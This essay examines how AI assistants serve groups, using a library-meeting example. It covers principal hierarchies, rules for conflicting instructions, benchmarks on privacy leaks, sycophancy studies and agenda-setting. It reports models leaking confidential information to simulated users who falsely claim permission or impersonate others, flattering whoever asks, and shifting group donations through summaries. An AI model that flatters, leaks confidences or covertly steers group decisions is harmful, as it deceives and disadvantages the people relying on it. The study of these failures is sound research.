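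Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its Claude models, and users. It also has a category that OpenAI's five levels lack, *non-principal humans*, which covers the other people in a conversation. Claude should care about their interests, but it doesn't act for them. If someone uses Claude as a translator, the person they are talking to is not a principal. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing their interests.

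This category fits Tom well. If the library set up the AI, the AI should be polite to him and tell him the truth, so it shouldn't pretend that no budget exists. But it doesn't have to tell him what the budget is.

The category helps less with Ruth and Ines, because both are users. The January 2026 text doesn't rank one user above another when it describes the three kinds of principal. An operator can give a user extra trust, or tell Claude to believe what users say about their jobs, so here too the answer depends on whether somebody has described the group beforehand. Askell and colleagues recommend more caution about instructions that loosen the limits on Claude's behaviour than about those that tighten them. By that standard, Claude should check "Tom's allowed to see the budget" more carefully than "Don't show anyone the budget", whoever says it.

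### Four rules for a group

A group could adopt any of four rules about whose instructions count.

| Rule | Ruth wants to stop, Ines wants to continue | Tom wants the budget |
|---|---|---|
| The host decides | Whoever called the meeting chooses | The host chooses, even if the budget is someone else's responsibility |
| All members are equal | One against one, so the AI has no answer | Tom has as good a claim as anyone, unless guests don't count |
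| Authority follows each person's role | Ruth chooses, if running meetings is part of her job | Whoever is responsible for the budget chooses |
| The group is one principal | The AI follows the group's own procedure, such as a vote | The group chooses, and can leave Tom out of the vote |

Having the host decide is quick, and the AI can usually identify the host from the invitation. But the host may just be the person who booked the call. If that was Joel, he could overrule his manager about the meeting and give away a budget that isn't his.

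Treating everyone as equal suits friends planning a trip until two of them disagree. Unless they have agreed on a way to settle disagreements, the AI is then likely to follow whoever spoke last or insisted most.

Authority by role works best for documents, because somebody is normally responsible for each one. It also lets one person have the final word on one subject but not another. Ruth might decide when the meeting ends, while Joel decides who sees the budget. But the AI needs to know who is responsible for what, and job titles are a poor guide to that. Yang and colleagues warn that an assistant built to follow seniority alone could reinforce an organisation's existing inequalities of power. They want authority to come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, and they want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

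Under the fourth rule, the AI takes instructions only from the group as a whole. This suits a committee that already has standing orders, and the AI doesn't have to choose between colleagues. However, it is slow, because even a small request, such as asking the AI to repeat a date, needs a vote. A majority also shouldn't be able to order the AI to reveal what Marek told it in private.

It seems wrong for the AI to choose between Ruth's and Ines's requests by judging which is best for everyone, because it would then be acting as chair without anyone having appointed it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the same caution on a larger scale. It explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that its models should follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal on their own.

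A mixture of these rules would probably work best in most workplaces. The person responsible for a document would decide whether to release it. The group's procedure would govern the discussion, and if there were none, the host or manager would decide. So the AI would tell Tom whom to ask for the budget and end the discussion for Ruth.

But Ines doesn't have to lose everything. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes a layer of software that always follows the person with the highest authority but also carries out any other requests that are compatible. In one example, one person wants a text to end with "Yours sincerely" and a lower-ranking one wants "Best regards". Only one ending can be used, but a third person's request for three bullet points fits with either. The AI at the library can likewise end the discussion, record the children's room as undecided, and put it on the next agenda. Ines still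 doesn't get her discussion today, but the write-up won't imply that she agreed to anything.

### Can models follow such a rule?

Yang and colleagues put the problem in mathematical form. The assistant should choose the action *a* that gives the highest value of

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*)

from among the actions that the group's policy permits. Here *U*ᵢ is how well the action serves person *i*, and *w*ᵢ is how much that person counts. Suppose ending the meeting is worth 4 to Ruth and −6 to Ines, and continuing is worth 0 to both. If they count equally, ending it scores −2 and the AI should continue. If Ruth counts double, it scores 8 − 6 = 2 and the AI should stop. Sending Tom the budget isn't a permitted action, so it makes no difference how much he wants it.

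The formula can't supply the weights or the policy. Yang and colleagues fixed them beforehand and tested whether models complied, so their results can't show which of the four rules is best. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, has three scenarios. In the first, people of different rank make requests that may conflict, as when a chief executive halts a project and an engineer asks to carry on with it. The model has to select the valid requests and then carry them out. In the second, it guards confidential information, such as a salary database, that only some people may see. In the third, it finds a meeting time that suits everyone who has to attend. These are the scores out of 100 for five of the models:

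| | Selects the right requests | Carries them out | Protects information | Serves authorised people | Schedules the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89 | 92 | 98 | 93 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 93 | 91 | 84 | 69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97 | 93 | 99 | 74 | 65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97 | 89 | 100 | 60 | 69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 30 | 82 | 59 | 23 |

The best models can nearly always work out whose request prevails when they know everyone's rank, but not every recent model can. GPT-5.2 scored only 57.

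Yang and colleagues also conclude that conflict between users makes models worse at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for example, fell from 94 percent when the requests were compatible to 87 percent when they clashed. One of their own checks casts some doubt on this. They reran the conflicting cases on four models, giving them only the top-ranking person's request. Two weaker models improved, by 6 and 11 points, but GPT-5.2 hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 7 points worse. The stronger models may therefore have done worse on the conflicting cases because the requests in them were harder.

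The researchers also tested whether models could set job titles aside. They told four models that authority came from responsibility for the task, not job title, and then usually gave the most authority to an intern or another junior employee. Three models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, probably because it still gave some weight to titles. If Joel is in charge of the budget, a model like that may sometimes defer to Ruth anyway.

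When one organiser who knew everybody's calendar did all the talking, four models' success rates at scheduling rose by 15 to 32 points. This supports letting one person speak for a group on practical matters, though the simulated organiser had no preferences of its own, and a real one might quietly favour a time that suited them. Other models played all the people in these scenarios, and replacing them with a weaker model lowered scheduling success by 3 to 28 points. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing assistants than for predicting how often one would succeed with real colleagues.

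### What one member tells it in private

Tom may not accept the first refusal. In the confidentiality tests, some simulated users falsely claimed to have permission, pressured the model or pretended to be someone else. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol protected almost everything, but its score for serving authorised people was only 60. An assistant that behaved this way would refuse Tom, but it would also often fail to help Joel, who is entitled to see the budget.

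The presence of other people can make a model more careful or less careful. GPT-5.2 leaked information in 32 percent of conversations when alone with the attacker and in none when the other users were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell 20 points over a conversation with others present, but only 7 when it was alone with the attacker.

Using private information without revealing it is a harder test for an AI. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 562 generated group chats in workplace teams of 20. In each chat, an AI speaks for one employee and has notes from earlier private conversations, which mix personal matters such as an illness with the employee's preferences and constraints. A colleague then asks the AI a reasonable question, such as one about scheduling. A good answer uses the preferences and leaves out the reason for them. If Marek has told the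 AI that he has hospital appointments on Tuesdays, it can tell the group that Tuesdays don't suit him.

The researchers compared replies to the whole group with replies that only one colleague would see. In both cases, they told the models that the employee was uncomfortable sharing highly sensitive information. Six of the seven models leaked private information more often in the group. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10 percent of the one-to-one replies and 23 percent of the group replies, and GPT-5.5 did so in 14 and 27 percent. One reason is that the AI has more judgements to make in a group. If it knows three private facts and four people are listening, it must judge 12 pairs of fact and listener, and a message to everyone is safe only if all 12 are acceptable.

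Without a warning about privacy, the same two models leaked much more often. The researchers then tried two defences: a strict instruction to protect privacy and a prompt that made the model check its reply in steps. An answer counted as useful if it used at least one of the employee's preferences or constraints.

| | Replies that leaked | Useful replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no defence | 49% | 82% |
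| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 9% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5, checking in steps | 13% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 39% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, strict instruction | 9% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, checking in steps | 18% | 74% |

The leak rates without a defence may somewhat overstate the problem, because the researchers counted every disclosure as a leak even though the employee had given no instructions about privacy, and some real employees wouldn't mind. But even with the strict instruction, the AI gave something away in about one reply in eleven, which is far too often for an AI that colleagues confide in every day.

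Better understanding alone may not fix this. Ruzzetti and colleagues asked the models simpler questions about the same chats, such as who was present and whether the whole group should hear a given fact. The Llama models leaked mostly because they failed to track who was present. The strongest models often answered all these questions correctly but still revealed the secret.

So it would be safer for software to withhold what members have said in confidence from the model whenever the model writes to the group. OpenAI's updated Spec has a section on memories and earlier conversations, but according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. Yang and colleagues also recommend checking permissions outside the model.

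For the library, this could mean one shared record of what everyone has said or seen, plus a private record for each member. When the AI writes to the group, the software would give it only the shared record. Before anything moved from Marek's private record to the shared one, he would approve the exact words, such as "Marek can't do Tuesdays". Tom shouldn't get the whole shared record, because the others may have discussed his firm before he joined.

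This is difficult to build. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for assistants shared by several people, also tests for leaks through shared memory and messages between agents. It labels each piece of information by whether it suits the task and which users may see it. Even the best models didn't reliably restrict information to the people entitled to see it.

Memory systems also lose track of who said what. *GroupMemBench* (Harari and Gabrilovich, 2026) tested leading systems on questions about group conversations. The best system averaged 46 percent overall, but only 27 percent on questions about information that had since changed. A simple keyword search matched or beat most of the specialised systems. The software should save the speaker and audience with each statement, because a model may not be able to reconstruct them later.

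Even with separate records, the AI must decide what to do when one member tells it a secret that the others would want to know. Suppose Joel tells the AI privately that he has applied for another job, and Ruth is about to put him in charge of the reopening. The AI can encourage Joel to tell her, but the decision is his. If Ruth asks the AI whether there is any reason not to choose Joel, "No" could be a lie and "I can't discuss that" would give him away. A better answer is "I never pass on what people tell me privately, so please ask him." This works only if the AI gives the same answer about everyone, including people who have told it nothing.

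The answer should be different if Joel confides that a fire exit doesn't open, because people could get hurt and his wish for privacy can't outweigh that. But he should know about this exception before he confides anything, so the group needs to agree on it when it sets up the AI. None of these benchmarks tested either situation.

### Speaking for someone who is absent

An AI may also attend a meeting in place of someone who can't be there, as the one in *Speak for Me* does. If Marek is ill and sends an AI, Marek is its principal, and its position is close to that of the negotiator in *Claude's Constitution*. It should be honest with Ruth, Ines and Joel, but it isn't there to look after their interests and needn't obey them.

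The others need to know this from the start. If the AI argues for keeping the children's room open, they should understand that it is making Marek's case, not giving neutral advice. They may also speak less freely once they realise everything they say could get back to him. The AI can introduce itself briefly: "I'm here for Marek. I'll tell him what you decide, and I can't agree to anything on his behalf."

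For the same reason, the AI that serves the whole group shouldn't also be Marek's representative. It would have to give the four of them impartial help while pressing one person's case, and nobody could tell which it was doing. The group's AI can still read out a message from Marek, as long as it says the message is his.

Marek should write down what his representative may tell people, what it may agree to and what it has to bring back to him. The chats in *MuPPET*, where the AI also speaks for one employee, show why he needs to specify what it may tell people. If Ruth asks whether Marek can work on the opening weekend, a careless representative might explain that he is having treatment, when "He isn't available" would do. If his notes don't cover the question, the representative should offer to ask him rather than guess from what he has said before.

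Marek's AI representative shouldn't have more authority than he does. If he couldn't approve spending in person, his AI can't approve it for him. The group should decide whether it can cast his vote, ideally before a close vote depends on it. Afterwards, Marek should get a list of everything it said in his name, and he should be able to correct any of it in front of the same people.

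## Does it favour some members over others?

Unlike Marek's representative, which is supposed to take his side, the AI that serves the whole library group isn't supposed to take sides, but it may do so anyway. Language models are prone to *sycophancy*, which means flattering people or agreeing with a view because of who holds it, when the evidence doesn't support it. In a group, pleasing one member can mean siding against another, who reads the same reply. Suppose Ines asks the AI, "Parents wouldn't mind waiting for the children's room, would they?" If it answers, "Good point, most would understand," it has contradicted Ruth in front of her staff without knowing anything about the parents.

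### Six possible favourites

In a private chat, the same person asks the question, speaks last, writes all the human messages, makes up the majority and usually owns the account. A test with one user therefore can't show which of these roles a model responds to. In a meeting, different people may hold these roles.

| Possible favourite | What it would look like at the library | Closest evidence |
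|---|---|---|
| The person asking | Ines asks about the parents, and the AI backs her | One user at a time |
| The last speaker | The AI backs Ines, then backs Ruth as soon as Ruth objects | One user at a time |
| The most talkative | Ruth makes her case five times, Marek makes his once, and the AI goes with Ruth | Untested in these studies |
| The majority | Three people remember the 12th, so the AI drops the 21st | AI agents only |
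| The highest in status | The AI accepts a claim from Ruth that it would question from Marek | One user at a time, with conflicting results |
| The account holder | Joel set up the AI, and it leans towards his views | One user at a time |

Researchers don't seem to have tested directly whether an AI favours some people in a group over others. The closest evidence is that the voice agent Lisa tended to side with whoever had the stronger opinion. But someone with a strong opinion may also talk more and argue better, and nobody swapped the partners' opinions to find out which of these caused Lisa to take their side.

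### The asker and the expert

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open models multiple-choice exam questions along with the user's opinion, which was always wrong. On average, the models agreed with it 63.7 percent of the time. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an authority on the subject changed agreement by no more than 4.4 percent in any model. Grammatical person had a larger effect, with opinions that began "I believe" raising agreement by an average of 13.6 percent over those that began "they believe".

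If the same thing happens in meetings, it would favour whoever talks to the AI. When Ruth asks, "Marek thinks the shelves need five days to put up, but I think two. Who's right?", she states her own view in the first person and Marek's in the third.

The effect may be much weaker in more capable models. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, point out that anyone's opinion is some evidence, so a model that shifts towards the user may only be responding to that evidence. To separate this from favouring the user, they asked models for probabilities, such as how likely a negotiation was to end in a deal, and credited the same prediction either to the user or to a named outsider. If a model answers 50 percent when the prediction is the outsider's, crediting it to the user would raise the answer, on average, to about 65 percent for a small Llama model, but only to about 52 percent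 for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini responded more to whether anyone gave an opinion than to whose it was. If it answered 50 percent with no prediction, the outsider's prediction would move it to 58 percent. In a meeting, that would favour people who state opinions over people who keep quiet.

On expertise, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, found the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had found. They let seven models answer exam questions and then suggested a different, wrong answer. The models generally gave way more often when the suggestion came from "the attending physician" or "a panel of senior economists" than when it was presented as the user's own belief. The results may differ partly because these experts had supposedly just reviewed the question, which is better evidence than a user's description of themselves. The models were also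 larger and mostly newer. Neither experiment is much like a meeting in which the AI knows from the staff list that Ruth is the manager.

The same experiment suggests that uncertainty may be one reason a model follows the last speaker. Before suggesting anything, Guo and colleagues asked a model each question 50 or 100 times and counted it as certain if it always gave the same answer. After the suggestions, GPT-5.4 dropped 14 percent of its answers to business questions when it was certain and 30 percent when it wasn't. On medical diagnosis, the figures were almost equal, at 17 and 18 percent. Llama 3.3 70B dropped 7 percent of its economics answers when it was certain and 77 percent when it wasn't.

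The researchers call it sycophancy when a model abandons an answer it was certain of, and attribute the rest of the switching to uncertainty. The distinction is useful because a model that doesn't know the answer has some reason to listen. But these figures come from a neutral prompt, "Consider this alternative option", in which nobody states a belief, so some of what they call sycophancy may be a response to the request to think again.

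An AI that isn't sure can reduce this problem by saying so. If it sides with Ines and then with Ruth a minute later, it looks as if Ruth has persuaded it. If it instead says, "I don't know how parents would react, and I can't tell from the documents," it supports neither of them.

An AI may favour the account holder because it knows more about them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 people, then had models give personal advice with and without information from those conversations. A memory profile, which is a summary of what a system has learned about its user, raised excessive agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. If Joel brings the AI into the meeting through his own account, it may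 have a profile of him and none of the others. A new account for the group would avoid this.

### Telling each side that it is right

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing ones in which the forum had cleared the person asking. They gave four models that person's account and, in a separate chat, an account of the same conflict from the other side. They counted it as sycophancy when a model cleared both people. DeepSeek did this for 82.3 percent of the conflicts through its developer interface, but for 43 percent on its consumer website. ChatGPT instead cleared both people more often on its website, by 24 percentage points.

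These figures may partly measure how readily a model accepts an account when it is given only one side. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother's version describes "a much-needed night with my coworkers".

In a group, the AI hears both sides, so it has less excuse for favouring one. It also can't tell Ruth and Ines separately that each of them is right, unless they consult it in private, and then both may claim its support. But it can still leave out its criticism. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, a 2026 study of seven models, found that the models often judged an action wrong when they assessed it independently but didn't tell the person who had done it.

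### Following the majority

Evidence about majorities is indirect because it comes from groups made up only of AI agents. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had two or three agents debate exam questions and looked at the debates where the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. When two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated common-sense questions, 86 percent of these debates ended without both agents giving the right answer, including some where they still disagreed. Agents that echoed the others were also much more likely to abandon a right answer, but this link is weaker evidence than it sounds because the model that scored the echoing was also used to detect changes of answer.

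Giving way to other agents isn't always sycophancy. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) identifies two other ways discussion can damage agents' reasoning, which it calls contextual fragility and consensus mechanism failure.

### A swap test

A developer can test for favouritism by holding a claim fixed, changing only who makes it, and comparing how often the AI agrees. Take 100 claims of the kind people make in meetings, half of them true, such as "The shelving takes two days to put up." Place each claim in the same transcript twice, once from the manager and once from a trainee. Suppose the AI agrees this often:

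| | Manager makes the claim | Trainee makes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 90% | 70% |
| False claims | 50% | 20% |
| All claims | 70% | 45% |

The gap is 25 points. The AI rejects three in ten of the trainee's true claims and accepts half of the manager's false ones, so the favouritism serves neither of them well.

The test needs a fair number of claims. If the AI agreed with only the manager on 30 of the 100 claims and with only the trainee on five, the gap would be 25 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. With 20 claims and the same proportions, the margin would be about 23 points, nearly as large as the gap.

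Similar swaps can test for the other kinds of favouritism, if each changes only one thing. Ines can speak before Ruth in one version and after her in the other, or the transcript can come from Joel's account and then from Marek's. A person may also have standing that their job title doesn't show. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) gave AI agents an invented record of earlier meetings in which one agent spoke first and the group adopted its proposals. The researchers then had either that agent or one with no such record give an opinion on something new. A developer could run the same test with people's names.

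Counting agreement will miss differences in tone. If the AI tells Marek "That's wrong, the email says the 21st" but tells Ruth "It might be worth double-checking the date", it has disagreed with both, but Ruth may not notice. The test should therefore cover how the AI disagrees. Klem and Peters found that all four models softened their criticism more on their consumer websites than through the developer interface, so the developer should run the test in the product the group will use.

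Closing the gap isn't enough either, because an AI that accepted half of everybody's false claims would have no gap. Something like this happened when Atwell and colleagues trained a very small Llama model on its own most consistent probability estimates. For an estimate starting at 50 percent, the extra influence of the user's opinion would have fallen from 26 points to 3, but the influence of an outsider's opinion would have risen from about zero to 16. The model favoured the user less partly because outsiders now swayed it too.

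### When a gap is justified

An AI should give more weight to members who are more often right about a subject, and doing so isn't favouritism. Suppose Joel is right about deliveries 80 percent of the time and Ruth 60 percent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the AI should multiply the odds that a claim is true by 80/20, or 4, if Joel makes it, and by 60/40, or 1.5, if Ruth does. If the AI has no other information and starts at 50 percent, it should go to 80 percent for Joel's claim and 60 percent for Ruth's.

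Good evidence nearly removes the gap between Joel and Ruth. Suppose the supplier's email leaves only a 1 percent chance that the shelving will come on the 12th. Joel's assurance that it will come then raises the chance to about 4 percent, and Ruth's raises it to 1.5 percent, so the AI should contradict either of them. A swap test therefore works best on claims that a document settles, because a large gap there is hard to justify. Where the answer depends on experience, the AI should give more weight to the person with relevant experience, regardless of rank, so it should lean towards Joel on deliveries even though Ruth is his manager.

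The AI should give new evidence, such as a call from the supplier, the same weight whoever brings it. If Ruth repeats the old date more firmly, she has added no evidence. A majority can also mislead. If Ruth, Ines and Marek all give the 12th because Joel told them so, the AI has only one source for that date.

One possible safeguard is to have the model assess a claim without seeing who made it. The software would replace the name with the person's relevant experience, such as "someone who handles the deliveries", and restore the name when the model writes the reply. The software could also check that the reply keeps any criticism from the assessment. This seems worth trying, but none of these studies tested it with a group.

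### Too much balance and too much dissent

A developer who is afraid of favouritism can easily overcorrect. If Joel says the shelving will arrive on the 12th and the supplier's email gives the 21st, an AI that replies "There are different views on the delivery date" is creating false balance. The reply spares Joel's feelings but gives his mistake the same weight as the supplier's own statement, so the group still doesn't know when the shelving is coming.

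Splitting the difference would be worse, because the shelving isn't coming on the 16th either. Compromise makes more sense when people want different things. If Ruth would spend £1,000 on a reopening party and Ines £2,000, then £1,500 may suit them both. But if the AI proposes the midpoint every time, Ines will learn to ask for £4,000, which moves the midpoint to £2,500. The AI should set out what each amount would buy and let them decide.

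An AI can also object by reflex. If it objects to every plan, the group learns nothing about a plan from its objection. Suppose instead that it objects to 80 percent of bad plans and 20 percent of good ones. If 20 plans in 100 are bad, it raises 32 objections, 16 of them to bad plans. A plan it objects to then has a 50 percent chance of being bad, up from 20 percent, so the group has a reason to look again.

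The AI debates give a little indirect evidence on how much dissent is useful. Yao and colleagues prompted each agent to be somewhere between a "peacemaker", which seeks agreement, and a "troublemaker", which readily disagrees. They recommend mixing the two, but when two copies of Qwen3-32B debated common-sense questions, accuracy rose only from 82.0 percent in the worst setting to 83.9 percent in the best. When Qwen debated Llama, two troublemakers did best, which doesn't fit the advice.

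### AI devil's advocates

Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. This often works badly, because the person may not mean what they say and colleagues may resent them for saying it. An AI in this role would at least not risk losing a job or friends.

In an early study, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model play devil's advocate. According to *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), their groups also had advice from another AI, and the devil's advocate argued against either that advice or the majority of the group. Arguing against the advice protects people from relying too much on a machine, while arguing against the majority helps members who disagree with it.

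Chiang later worked on the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues. After each new message, a model scored a counterargument from 0 to 100, with higher scores if people had agreed quickly and nobody had objected. The AI facilitator sent one only if its score was above 70 and higher than the scores for a summary and for a nudge to a quiet member. Most participants received at least one counterargument. Yet for the same amount of talk, groups with the AI wrote nearly 60 percent more messages of agreement than groups without it. Evidently, a devil's advocate doesn't have to leave a group divided, although the summaries and nudges may have produced much of that agreement.

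*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether dissent from an AI helps in a harder case, when someone disagrees with their seniors. In the study, 96 people in South Korea joined 24 text chats, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose a new team leader in one task and a contractor in another. The researchers told seniors to prefer the safe choice and juniors the bold one, and juniors believed the seniors would decide whether they got a bonus.

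Every group did one task without AI. In the other task, half the groups had an AI that questioned the majority's view every eight messages. The remaining groups had the same AI, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. Juniors gave these average ratings out of 7:

| | No AI | AI makes its own arguments | AI also passes on the junior's |
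|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors had a better experience when the AI made its own arguments. One said it felt as if they weren't the only person who stood out. But the juniors felt no safer, and the final decisions in the experiment matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time.

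The private channel was meant to protect juniors but made things worse. They had to work out what to tell the AI while following the discussion, then wait up to eight messages for it to speak. Then they often watched the seniors dismiss their idea. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. One student had felt similarly hurt when the others dismissed a point that Bob, the shared proxy, had made.

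Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the exact ratings could easily change in a larger study. Lee and colleagues also report that the private channel increased juniors' participation, but juniors typed more characters without sending more messages, and the difference in characters was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the AI improved anyone's decision. A similar earlier experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), also found that AI counterarguments made people more satisfied, especially those in the minority, but increased mental workload.

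An AI that always argues against the majority favours whoever is outnumbered. In these groups that was the junior. If three trainees disagreed with one manager, the AI would side with the manager, whatever the evidence.

When only Marek thinks the shelves need five days, the AI should consider what supports his claim, not how many people oppose it. If the fitter's quote gives five days, it can say, "Marek's right, the quote allows five days." That credits him for a point he made in his own name, and Ruth can check the quote. If the quote gives two days, the AI should tell him so as plainly as it would tell her.

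## Can it steer the result without anyone noticing?

An AI can treat every member of the library group alike, make no false statements, and still have a large influence on what they decide. Drafting the agenda, summing up each item and proposing when to move on are forms of *agenda-setting*, because they influence which matters the group discusses, in what order, in what words and for how long.

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes an early attempt to study this kind of influence. The researchers belonged to a flying club that was about to vote on which aircraft to own. A few hundred combinations were still possible, members disagreed strongly, and the club would meet only once. The researchers had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that a person can sometimes control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda.

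### How the order of votes can decide the winner

Suppose Marek is away, and the other three have to choose between opening in March without the children's room ("part-opening"), opening in March with a temporary children's corner in the hall ("corner"), and waiting until April to open everything ("April").

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Part-opening | April | Corner |
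| Ruth | April | Corner | Part-opening |
| Joel | Corner | Part-opening | April |

They vote on two options at a time and drop the loser. Ines and Joel prefer part-opening to April, Ines and Ruth prefer April to the corner, and Ruth and Joel prefer the corner to part-opening. Each option therefore beats one rival and loses to the other, and whichever option enters the voting last will win:

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
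|---|---|---|
| April beats corner | Part-opening beats April | Part-opening |
| Corner beats part-opening | April beats corner | April |
| Part-opening beats April | Corner beats part-opening | Corner |

Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle, and the trick fails without one. If Joel swapped his first two choices, part-opening would beat both rivals and win in any order. Cycles should also be fairly rare with three people and three options. If every ranking were equally likely, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce one.

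The trick also depends on people voting for the option they like best in each round. The agenda in the top row leaves Ruth with her last choice. If she expects this, she can vote for the corner in the first round, and it will win that round and then beat part-opening.

Cycles become much more common when options differ in several ways at once, such as date, cost and floor space. Richard McKelvey established this in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). Feld, Grofman and Miller explain in *Limits on Agenda Control* that his theorem implies that one person who controls the agenda can almost always get the outcome they want. McKelvey showed in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) that this can include an outcome that everyone likes less than another option.

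In the library example, suppose there is a fourth option, opening everything in May. All three people think May is worse than April, but Ines and Ruth prefer May to the corner. The group first votes between part-opening and April, and part-opening wins. The corner then beats part-opening, and May beats the corner. The library stays shut until May, although all three would rather have opened it in April.

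This power is limited. Feld and colleagues found that voting moves much more easily towards the centre of a group's opinions than away from it, so realistic agendas will probably end near the middle.

### Two true summaries

Most meetings take matters one at a time and treat earlier decisions as settled, though few hold a series of paired votes. If the AI lists the opening date before the children's room, the group may fix on March before anyone asks what visitors will find there. The group may also choose differently if the AI words the choice as "open on time or delay" rather than "open incomplete or open complete". The AI may return to Ines's unfinished point but not to Marek's. If it proposes moving on just after Ines has spoken, her proposal may stand only because nobody had time to answer it.

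A summary can do several of these things at once. Suppose the group has spent five minutes on the opening and made four points. Joel said that three of the four rooms will be ready by 15 March. Ruth said that most visitors come for the fourth, the children's room. Ines pointed out that the council has already announced a March opening, and Marek worried about how a half-open library would look. The AI could sum up in either of these ways:

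- "Three of the four rooms will be ready by 15 March, and the council has announced a March opening. What should we tell parents about the fourth?"
- "The room most visitors come for won't be ready by 15 March. Is it worth opening without it?"

Both sentences are accurate, so checking them against the transcript would reveal no error. But the group will probably start on a letter to parents after the first, and reconsider the date after the second.

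### Small shifts in real donations

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, looked for this kind of influence with real money at stake. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation among three charities, and then each person entered their own split. The groups that agreed most closely had the most say over where $7,200 went. In the larger of two experiments, 225 groups did this once on their own, once with an AI that mainly summarised, and once with an AI that watched for problems such as agreeing too soon.

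Neither AI significantly changed how closely people agreed. But the average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising AI than without an AI, and 5.5 points lower with the other AI. The larger drop is about a sixth of an equal share, which would be 33%. Neither AI was supposed to favour a charity. The researchers noticed in the transcripts that the AI often restated splits people had proposed, including extreme ones, which may have made an unusual suggestion look like a natural starting point.

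That explanation is plausible but unproven, and the larger shift came from the AI whose main role was not to summarise. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and each charity came up in only about 75 groups per condition. The analysis also compared people's final splits, so some of the difference may come from what they thought before the discussion.

Participants preferred having an AI, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but they didn't share turns more evenly than before. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI shifted the money. A developer who relies on satisfaction ratings would therefore miss the problem.

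No single group could have noticed the shift either, because a group that gives 28 percent can't know that it would otherwise have given 33. If the share a charity receives has a standard deviation of 20 points across groups, a researcher would need about 200 groups with the AI and 200 without it to reliably detect a shift of 5.5 points.

### The Habermas Machine

The main experiment on AI-written group statements is by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, which appeared in *Science*. Their system, built at Google DeepMind, is the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Its users don't talk to one another. Each writes to the AI privately, and the AI drafts a statement that it expects the whole group to endorse:

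1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the leading statements, which people then rank for themselves.
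5. Everyone privately criticises the winner. The system drafts and ranks revised statements in the same way, and people vote again.

The simulated election can use the Schulze method, which considers the results of all the pairings together, so nobody gains by choosing the order of the pairings. The system can still steer the result through the candidates it drafts and any mistakes it makes in predicting people's votes.

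In all, 5,734 adults in the UK took part. In 75 groups of six, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the AI's, with a bonus if the group preferred it. These mediators were trained for the task but weren't professionals. Participants chose the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and less likely to express the writer's own opinion, but no better at including the minority's view.

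The researchers also estimated how much weight each statement gave to majority and minority opinions. Minorities made up 29 percent of the average divided group, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29 percent. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36 percent. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29 to 32 percent of the divided discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

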